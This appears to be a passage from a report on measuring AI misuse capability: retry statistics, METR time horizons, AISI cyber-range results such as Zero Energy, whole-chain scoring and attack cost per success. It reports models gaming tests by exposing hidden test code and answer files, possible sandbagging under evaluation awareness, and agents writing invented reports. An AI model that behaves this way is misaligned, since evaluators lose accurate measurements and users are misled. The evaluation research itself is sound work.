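Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 percent of runs and gets five tries. It fails all five with probability 0.7^5, or 16.8 percent, so its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 83.2 percent. Its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
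| 10 percent | 41.0 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 30 percent | 83.2 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 60 percent | 99.0 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.999 percent | 59.0 percent |

Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker can retry freely. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can run an agent five times and throw away four failures without anyone noticing, provided they can pay for the runs and recognise the one that worked. A novice in a laboratory might not be able to tell which attempt had worked.

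An attacker who gets only one chance, perhaps because a failed intrusion would alert the defenders, has a 30 percent chance of success. The strict measure shows whether the attacker could have relied on the agent beforehand. An agent that succeeds in all five rehearsals only once in 410 sets is a poor choice for an operation the attacker cannot repeat. The strict measure also gives the probability that a plan needing five successes in a row will work.

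Both formulas can mislead when applied to an average over several tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50 percent. Putting 50 percent into the formulas gives a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five runs and a 3 percent chance of five successes. Applying the formulas to each task and then averaging the results gives 66 and 34 percent. Retrying helps on far fewer tasks than the average suggests, because the agent would fail many of them every time, but the agent is also much more dependable on the tasks it can do.

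### What a dozen runs can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy network do not prove that it always succeeds there. An agent with a true success rate of 74 percent would succeed 12 times in a row about 2.5 percent of the time. A two-sided 95 percent confidence interval allows 2.5 percent at each end, so it runs from about 74 to 100 percent. A single failure in the 12 runs would have reduced the lower limit to 62 percent, so it matters that GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only the runs that finished.

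Zero successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. This is a one-sided 95 percent limit, which suits the question of how high the rate might be (the two-sided limit is 31 percent). Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of safety if an attacker can easily retry. At a rate of 26 percent, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once 78 percent of the time.

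Evaluators would need 72 straight successes to put the lower limit on an agent's success rate at 95 percent, and about 370 to put it at 99 percent.

Small samples also make it hard to rank models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Even a narrow interval would only describe chance variation between runs on one network, not how the models would do on another.

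### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

A time horizon summarises reliability over tasks of different lengths. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working.

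In a simple form of the curve, t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The two horizons are close together when β is large, because success falls off sharply near h, and far apart when β is small, because the model sometimes fails even on short tasks.

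A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. On the simple curve, those figures imply a 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds. This extrapolation is absurd, but it helps explain why METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

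For an attacker who gets one chance, the 80 percent horizon is the more useful of the two, though one attempt in five would still fail.

### AISI's cyber horizon before its tasks ran out

AISI tracks an 80 percent horizon on small, self-contained cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon in this setup is 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

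Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and the tasks became too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. A fitted curve can show where success drops off only if models fail some tasks, so near-perfect results can support a lower limit on the horizon but hardly any upper limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend.

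The times that humans take to complete the tasks are another weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The same analysis found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so the speed of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

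Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple also does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons also differ between fields. In a note on their limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. A software horizon is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would run, for example, a fraud that depends on clicking through websites.

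### How to score a run that cheats

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Suppose an agent cheats in three of ten runs, succeeds without cheating in four and fails in the other three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if testers discard the cheating runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

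This choice determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In its intermediate submissions for some runs, the model hid code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
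|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding runs is less neutral than it sounds because it removed all the data from several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. This is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

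One argument for counting cheating as success is that an attacker does not care whether an agent breaks the rules. But this also gives credit for shortcuts that a real target would not offer, such as exploiting a hidden test suite. Counting cheating as failure avoids this problem, though it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. For misuse, evaluators could check whether each shortcut would also exist outside the test, as a weak password the designers left in by accident might, but an answer file would not.

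METR thought, based on other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the leading models of the time. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since published an update on abilities relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks reduce the saturation problem, but open-ended ones need human graders,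 which makes hundreds of repeated runs much harder to score.

### The model's reliability and the attacker's gain

An agent's success rate measures the reliability of the model. To find how much reliability AI adds to an attacker, evaluators also need to know how often the attacker succeeds without AI. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network in 60 percent of runs. A criminal group that already succeeds 50 percent of the time gains 10 percentage points by handing the work to the agent, while a group that succeeds 5 percent of the time gains 55.

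Tests of autonomous agents usually lack this comparator. METR bases its time horizons on human times, but only from successful attempts, so the horizons reflect how difficult tasks are for people without showing how often people fail at them. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

The agent runs by Sperisen and colleagues come closer to a proper comparison, because people in the RAND trial had already attempted the same challenges with and without AI. The agent completed even the harder chains, which almost no one in the trial had completed. The added reliability for novices was therefore large, at least on those undefended targets. A similar comparison for professional attackers would require repeated attempts on the network by professionals, but each person could make only one fresh attempt because they would remember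 the way in.

### Why a measured rate may be a floor

A success rate means little without its token limit, because the limit can turn a success into a failure. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber suite. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its larger simulated networks and thinks performance would probably improve with more.

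AISI keeps the low token limit to compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit may understate progress as well as current ability.

Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through suitable instructions, tools and scaffolds. AISI says the simple scaffold it uses understates what models can do.

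Test awareness is harder to correct for. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He worries that sandbagging may have affected GPT-6.2 Astra's biological tests, where some scores fell slightly, but awareness alone does not show that it did. Awareness could also raise a score if the model uses what it infers about the test to find a shortcut.

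Other test conditions can make a measured success rate higher than the rate in real operations. Test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that the time horizon at 80 percent reliability on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Although that work is research rather than crime, attackers also face incomplete information and goals that no program can check. A rate measured on an undefended network may be a lower bound on what the model could do there with more tokens and better tools, but still be well above what it would achieve against a company whose security staff respond.

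## Whole attack chains compared with isolated subtasks

A success rate applies only to the task the agent attempted, and most test tasks cover one part of an attack. A subtask score is the result of testing one step of a harm pathway alone. An attack usually needs end-to-end completion, which means finishing every step in one run without help between steps. Evaluators can test this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. Ranges take much longer to build than single tasks, so evaluators would save time if subtask scores could replace them.

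### What a subtask score leaves out

An evaluator who tests a single step has to supply whatever the earlier steps should have produced, such as a password. In a full attack, the agent has to find the password, recognise that it is useful and still have it many hours later. Keeping it can be hard because a long run can produce more text than a model can process at once. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), long runs on one of AISI's ranges relied on context compaction, which condenses the earlier record of a run to make room. If compaction removes a detail the agent needs, the agent may fail a later step that it could otherwise do.

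When subtasks are tested separately, the evaluator also decides which step comes next. An agent on a real network could try dozens of things, most of them useless, and has to choose among them and know when to give up. Each subtask also starts from a clean copy of the system, but an agent halfway through an attack may already have made a mistake that broke something it needs later.

Irregular builds its test scenarios from attack trees, which record what each step requires and depends on. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix errors they caused. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks hide these failures and therefore "underestimate operational risk". For misuse, such tests should usually overestimate the risk, because hiding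 a model's failures makes it look more useful to an attacker than it is.

Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes an April 2025 contest in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges set by Hack The Box, about as well as 403 human teams did. The humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. This is Hack The Box's own account, from an announcement of a product for testing AI agents, and models have improved greatly since then.

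### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has ten steps and an agent passes each one in 90 percent of isolated tests. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole attack 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the time. If the agent can retry each step once, the chance of failing a step twice is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so it completes the attack 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, of the time. These results change if the steps or retries are not independent.

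| Assumption about ten steps that each have a 90 percent pass rate | Runs that complete the chain |
|---|---|
| Steps are independent, with no retries | 35 percent |
| One retry at each step, as likely to work as the first try | 90 percent |
| One retry at each step, which works half the time | 60 percent |
| One retry of the whole chain, from the beginning | 58 percent |
| The same tenth of runs would fail every step | 90 percent |
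| Every run would fail exactly one step, a different one for each tenth of runs | 0 percent |

The third row is more realistic than the second for many failures, because an agent that fails for lack of a skill will probably fail the retry too. The last two rows are extremes that show that, even without retries, ten scores of 90 percent are compatible with a completion rate anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

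The steps of a real task are rarely independent. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the published results imply that 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, 18 percent at assembling DNA and 12 percent at producing the virus. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2 percent, or about one of the group's 76 people, but five people succeeded at all three tasks. The same calculation for the group with AI gives between one and two people, and four succeeded. People who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, so multiplying the rates underestimated how many people would succeed at all three by a factor of nearly four across the two groups.

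Agents may show the same pattern if a good early decision helps with every later step. An agent may also avoid a step it can't do by taking another route. If an attack has two independent routes and the agent completes each 35 percent of the time, it has a 58 percent chance of completing at least one. Both effects make a chain easier than evaluators would expect from the subtask scores, while lost information, bad choices and lasting mistakes make it harder. Evaluators have to run the whole chain to tell which effects are stronger.

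### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attack begins after the intruder has gained access to the network.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Most of that difference comes from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

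AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between the two versions. If the difference is real, a small improvement at each step could account for it. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the pass rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise the completion rate from 30 to 60 percent. A test of any single step would need thousands of runs to measure that improvement reliably.

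The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. Testing the industrial steps separately would have shown whether the model could carry them out. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so.

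The newer version also solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt, but completed the two ranges on only 60 and 30 percent of attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because those tasks take an expert eight to 12 hours and the range attack takes longer. But the open-weight model GLM-5.2 shows a similar gap. AISI found that it matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks at all four difficulty levels, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many single tasks.

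Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

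Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, from a second-hand summary, that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route through Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

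GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The five hours in Engadget's headline was the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

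The models received only the objective, so they had to choose their own next steps and carry information from one step to the next. Scores on isolated subtasks don't measure these abilities. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

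The misconfigured router, however, removed part of the chain. The models were supposed to break into the outer machines first, but they could reach the protected internal services directly from their starting machine. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login credentials. AISI plans to fix the fault and test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Until then, Zero Energy is evidence only about what the models can do once inside a network.

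Other conditions also made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network's automated protection had no human or AI team behind it.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow: to recover one administrator's password hash. The models did not have to steal research, disrupt the business or keep their access.

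Some differences from real networks are harder to interpret. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. It also lacks the user mistakes and forgotten old systems that help attackers. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which refers to the models' capabilities, not their success rate against defended companies.

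### What Zero Energy adds to each role

Zero Energy is mainly evidence about reliability, since it shows how often two unaided agents reached one goal under stated conditions. The change from no successes to success every time is large enough to trust despite the small samples.

The times and costs are useful for measuring efficiency, but they can't show a saving without a comparison, and AISI's published figures don't include how long human professionals take to attack the same network. The design review is a poor substitute, since checking a plan for weaknesses is different from spending days attacking the finished network. On scale, the result shows that an operator need not guide each step, but AISI did not measure how many networks one operator could attack at once.

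The models succeeded despite the automated protection, but the test shows little about evasion because nobody was there to act on an alert. Haigh said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he also said such attacks would be detectable, but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

AISI did not measure skill uplift either, because no people took part. Sperisen and colleagues' tests on easier targets suggest that an agent that needs only an objective could plausibly help a novice a great deal. But a novice would still need a model without working safeguards, a way into the network, and a way to avoid its defenders or act faster than them. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing against active defenders, which would help measure the last of these.

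A whole-chain result can also bear directly on a developer's safety threshold. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity as either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, which evaluators could test largely one flaw at a time. The second is devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to a test of this second ability, apart from the missing defenders and the head start. No set of subtask scores could show that a model has it.

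### Partial credit

Before April 2026, no model completed The Last Ones, so completion rates could not show whether models were improving. Partial credit measures how far each run gets, so it can show progress long before a model finishes an attack. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

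The average number of steps completed can hide the most important result, though, which is how often a model finishes the whole attack. A model that stops after 16 of 32 steps in every run has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest. Steps also differ in difficulty and consequence, so completing 22 of 32 steps does not mean doing 69 percent of the work or the damage. A real intruder who gets that far might have nothing of value or might already have done serious harm.

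Partial credit also does not explain why a run stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record cannot show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and work for that long. Evaluators could find out by starting new runs at the step where the model stalled and giving it everything it needs from the earlier steps. It probably lacks the skill if it still fails, whereas success would mean the problem probably lies in what it did before that step.

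The distinction matters because attackers can help their agents. Suppose an agent fails only at step 12, and a human operator can do that step in ten minutes. The agent's completion rate is zero, but the two together may complete the attack every time. Help can also come from another model. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. Full completion is therefore the better measure for autonomous attacks, while where and how often agents stall is more informative about assisted ones.

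Evaluators can measure progress against a fixed list of steps only if they know the attack route. Zero Energy had no planted route to divide into steps, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero does not show how close it came to succeeding. On ranges that do have a list, an agent may skip steps by finding a shortcut. AISI has reported models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators need to check how the agent reached its milestones in each run.

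An average is much more useful if evaluators also publish the share of runs that completed the whole chain and the point where each run stopped. They can then calculate, for each milestone, what share of the runs that reached it also reached the next. A low share would identify a bottleneck for the model, which may not be the step that is hardest for human attackers.

### Laboratory work without a complete run

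Evaluators cannot run an equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons. A cyber range contains real software, so breaking into it is close to breaking into a real network, but an end-to-end biological test would require someone to make a dangerous agent. Researchers therefore have to use harmless materials, stop at intermediate milestones or simulate the laboratory.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested each task separately, so it did not measure whether people could use the product of one task in the next. In a real project, a poor early result could ruin every later step, so the share of people who succeeded at all the separate tasks may overestimate the share who would finish a connected project. The trial's stepwise milestones have the same weakness as partial credit on a cyber range, because an early lead does not always last.

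A simulated laboratory workflow can test some of what the separate tasks leave out, because the model chooses an experiment, receives a simulated result and decides what to do next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score so far. The index tests general science rather than hazardous work, but its format measures planning and learning from results, which question-and-answer tests mostly miss.

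However, a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of. A model can complete a simulated procedure without anyone contaminating a sample, misreading an instrument or handling cells too roughly. Simulated results also arrive at once, while a laboratory mistake may not show up for days, when the material may be gone. In the ten-step example, allowing one immediate retry of each failed step gives a 90 percent completion rate. If errors become visible only at the end, the one retry has to repeat the whole procedure, and the rate falls to 58 percent. A simulation that reports every error immediately could greatly overstate how often real work would succeed.

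## Accounting for time and money

A completion rate leaves out the time and money spent repeating failed procedures. An efficiency endpoint has to include both across the whole task, because AI often saves time or money in one step but requires more in another. For example, an operator who no longer writes code may spend hours checking the agent's code.

A full account includes the hours people work, including time spent checking the AI's output, as well as the elapsed time from start to finish, model charges and equipment costs. It also includes the time and money spent on failed attempts. Evaluators need the same figures for people who do the task without AI. The table gives an invented example in which a specialist's time costs $60 an hour.

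| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human work per attempt | 10 hours ($600) | 2 hours, half of it checking ($120) |
| Model charges per attempt | none | $20 |
| Rented server per attempt | $10 | $10 |
| Elapsed time per attempt | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Attempts that succeed | 80 percent | 50 percent |
| **Cost per success** | **$763** | **$300** |
| **Human hours per success** | **12.5** | **4** |
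| **Elapsed hours per success** | **12.5** | **10** |

The full cost falls by a factor of about 2.5. Comparing only the $20 model charge with the $600 wage would overstate the saving as 30-fold. Human hours fall by two thirds, but elapsed time falls by only a fifth because more attempts fail. A gang with few skilled members would care most about human hours, while an attacker trying to use a software flaw before the maker fixes it would care more about elapsed time and might run several attempts at once.

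Human work is easy to overlook when an agent seems to do everything. Sperisen and colleagues report a total of less than $20 for their agent runs, but this covers only model charges, not the time of the person who had to step in when a process hung. Checking an agent's output can take longer than stepping in. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent had barely examined the program but still wrote a full report. A user who could not tell that such a report was invented might waste hours acting on it.

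### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that includes failed attempts. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If an evaluator makes N runs at an average cost of c, and a share p of them succeed, the number of runs cancels out:

**expected cost per success = (N × c) ÷ (N × p) = cost per run ÷ success rate**

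Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges, which it ran on a leading model of the time. One involved a program that used encryption incorrectly. The other required the model to exploit a known flaw and move between machines on a network.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7 percent | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
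| Network | 4.16 percent | $40.18 | $7.15 | about $965 |

A successful run usually costs less than a failed one because the model stops as soon as it reaches the goal, while a failed run usually continues to its limit. On the network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 and a failed run about $42, and there were about 23 failures for every success. An evaluator who reported only the $7.15 would leave out the failed runs and understate the cost of getting one success by a factor of 135.

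The limit on each run therefore affects the result. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps on the network challenge and 100 on the encryption challenge. If every success on the network challenge had come before the run cost $15, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would pay only about $350 per success. But a limit that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate*, a paper on the costs of security agents, compares results under different spending limits. On the hacking tasks in Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash had clear room to improve with a larger budget, while GPT-5.5 solved most of its challenges below the lower limit. A larger budget made much less difference on a set of defensive tasks. Irregular suggests setting the limit based on what the relevant attackers could afford.

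Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved. The dollar figures are less certain than they look, because successes were rare and Irregular does not give the number of runs. If the 4.16 percent success rate came from one success in 24 runs, for example, a 95 percent confidence interval for the expected cost would run from about $190 to $38,000.

### The spread around the average

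Even if the success rate is known exactly, an attacker may pay much more or less than the average. At a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts for one success. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one success first exceeds 50 percent at 69 attempts and 95 percent at 299. The average is higher than the median because a few unlucky attackers need several hundred attempts. The next table shows the same calculation for Irregular's cases.

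| | 1 percent success, $1 per run | Encryption challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a success | 69 runs, $69 | 41 runs, $156 | 17 runs, $683 |
| Average | 100 runs, $100 | 59 runs, $224 | 24 runs, $965 |
| 95 percent chance of a success | 299 runs, $299 | 175 runs, $667 | 71 runs, $2,853 |

An attacker who can spend only the average cost of a success has roughly a one in three chance of failing. For someone who needs one success, the cost of a 95 percent chance is a better estimate of the budget needed. A group that expects hundreds of successes can use the average, since good and bad luck largely cancel out.

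### When attackers can retry and when they cannot

Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can target many systems, can retry, and suffer little when an attempt fails. Defenders then have to find the real threats among failed attempts and ordinary traffic, which may cost them more than the attack costs the attacker. Even with a success rate of only 1 percent, an attacker who spends $1 per run would spend $100 per success on average, which many criminals can afford.

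A success rate averaged across many targets doesn't show whether repeated attempts on one target will eventually work. Suppose an agent can always break into one system in a hundred and never into the other 99, so its overall success rate is 1 percent. A criminal who will accept any victim pays for an average of 100 attempts per success. An attacker who needs one particular system will probably never break in, however much they spend.

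Failures can also cost more than the fees for using the model. If each failed attempt on the encryption challenge cost an attacker another $50, perhaps to replace a blocked server, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $3,100. For an attacker who gets only one chance, the success rate matters more than the cost. Irregular accepts that its measure is a poor guide for such operations, which are often carried out by states or groups aligned with them.

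The measure also leaves out setup costs unless evaluators add them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, one competing team spent about 500 hours building its AI system, while another participant spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents. At $60 an hour, the first setup would cost about $30,000 and the second about $1,000. An attacker may pay more per success than an evaluator if they can't build a similar system, or less if they already have better tools.

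### Tasks that no run has solved

The formula can't be used for a task with no successes, because it would divide by zero. For such tasks, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, including on any human help or extra tools. Failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit on the model's ability than failure after spending $2.

If many runs all fail, the total spent on them gives a lower limit on the expected cost per success. The 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent. If the runs cost $10,000 in total, the lower limit is about $3,300.

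Evaluators should also report the limit on each run. A thousand runs at $10 each can't show whether the model would succeed in a single run costing $500. Irregular treats a task with zero successes as probably beyond the model's ability, but a few failed runs are weak evidence of that.

### Falling prices and token counts

A cost in dollars goes out of date when model prices change. Irregular warns that an attack costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and recommends repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts with the dollar figures. The token count makes it possible to separate three causes of a change:

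**model cost per success = tokens per run × price per token ÷ success rate**

A tenfold fall in cost per success could come entirely from lower prices, or from a model that uses half as many tokens at half the price and succeeds 2.5 times as often. Lower prices make an attack more affordable even if the model's abilities don't improve, and Irregular rightly counts this as a real change in risk. Reporting token counts alongside costs, as AISI's Zero Energy results do, lets anyone update the estimate when prices change. Input and output tokens should be counted separately because companies usually charge different prices for them. Comparisons of token counts between models are rougher because models divide text into tokens differently.

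Human work does not become cheaper at the same rate as model use. In the invented example at the start of this section, free model use would lower the cost per success only from $300 to $260. Raising the success rate from 50 to 75 percent instead would lower it to $200, because people would prepare and check fewer failed attempts.

### Why human baselines are scarce

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a model's score on a cyber test does not show whether attackers would use the model. They ask evaluators to measure how well attackers do without AI, compare models with the tools attackers already have, and include economic metrics. They consider lower cost one of the main reasons to expect attackers to adopt a tool.

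METR estimates that AI costs about one thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do. In one case, an AI agent debugged a software library for less than $2, while a skilled person would have needed more than two hours. But the estimate covers only tasks that the AI could do, so it excludes any money an attacker would waste on the others.

Reducing the time or money that one step takes may also change little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another monitoring group recorded a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals, though they acknowledge that attackers may instead have been slow to adopt AI.

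Lukošiūtė and Swanda did not include the baseline they asked for in their own test. They gave three models 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered more than 90 percent of them, and the two best models gave correct answers about half the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged that this would speed up attackers' work only modestly, but they did not time anyone.

Human baselines are slow and expensive to produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that designing a study, obtaining ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and researchers have to watch participants throughout. Experts are also hard to recruit. Even with a good baseline, the price of an attacker's time is uncertain, since a criminal in a low-wage country may work for far less than an American security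 consultant.

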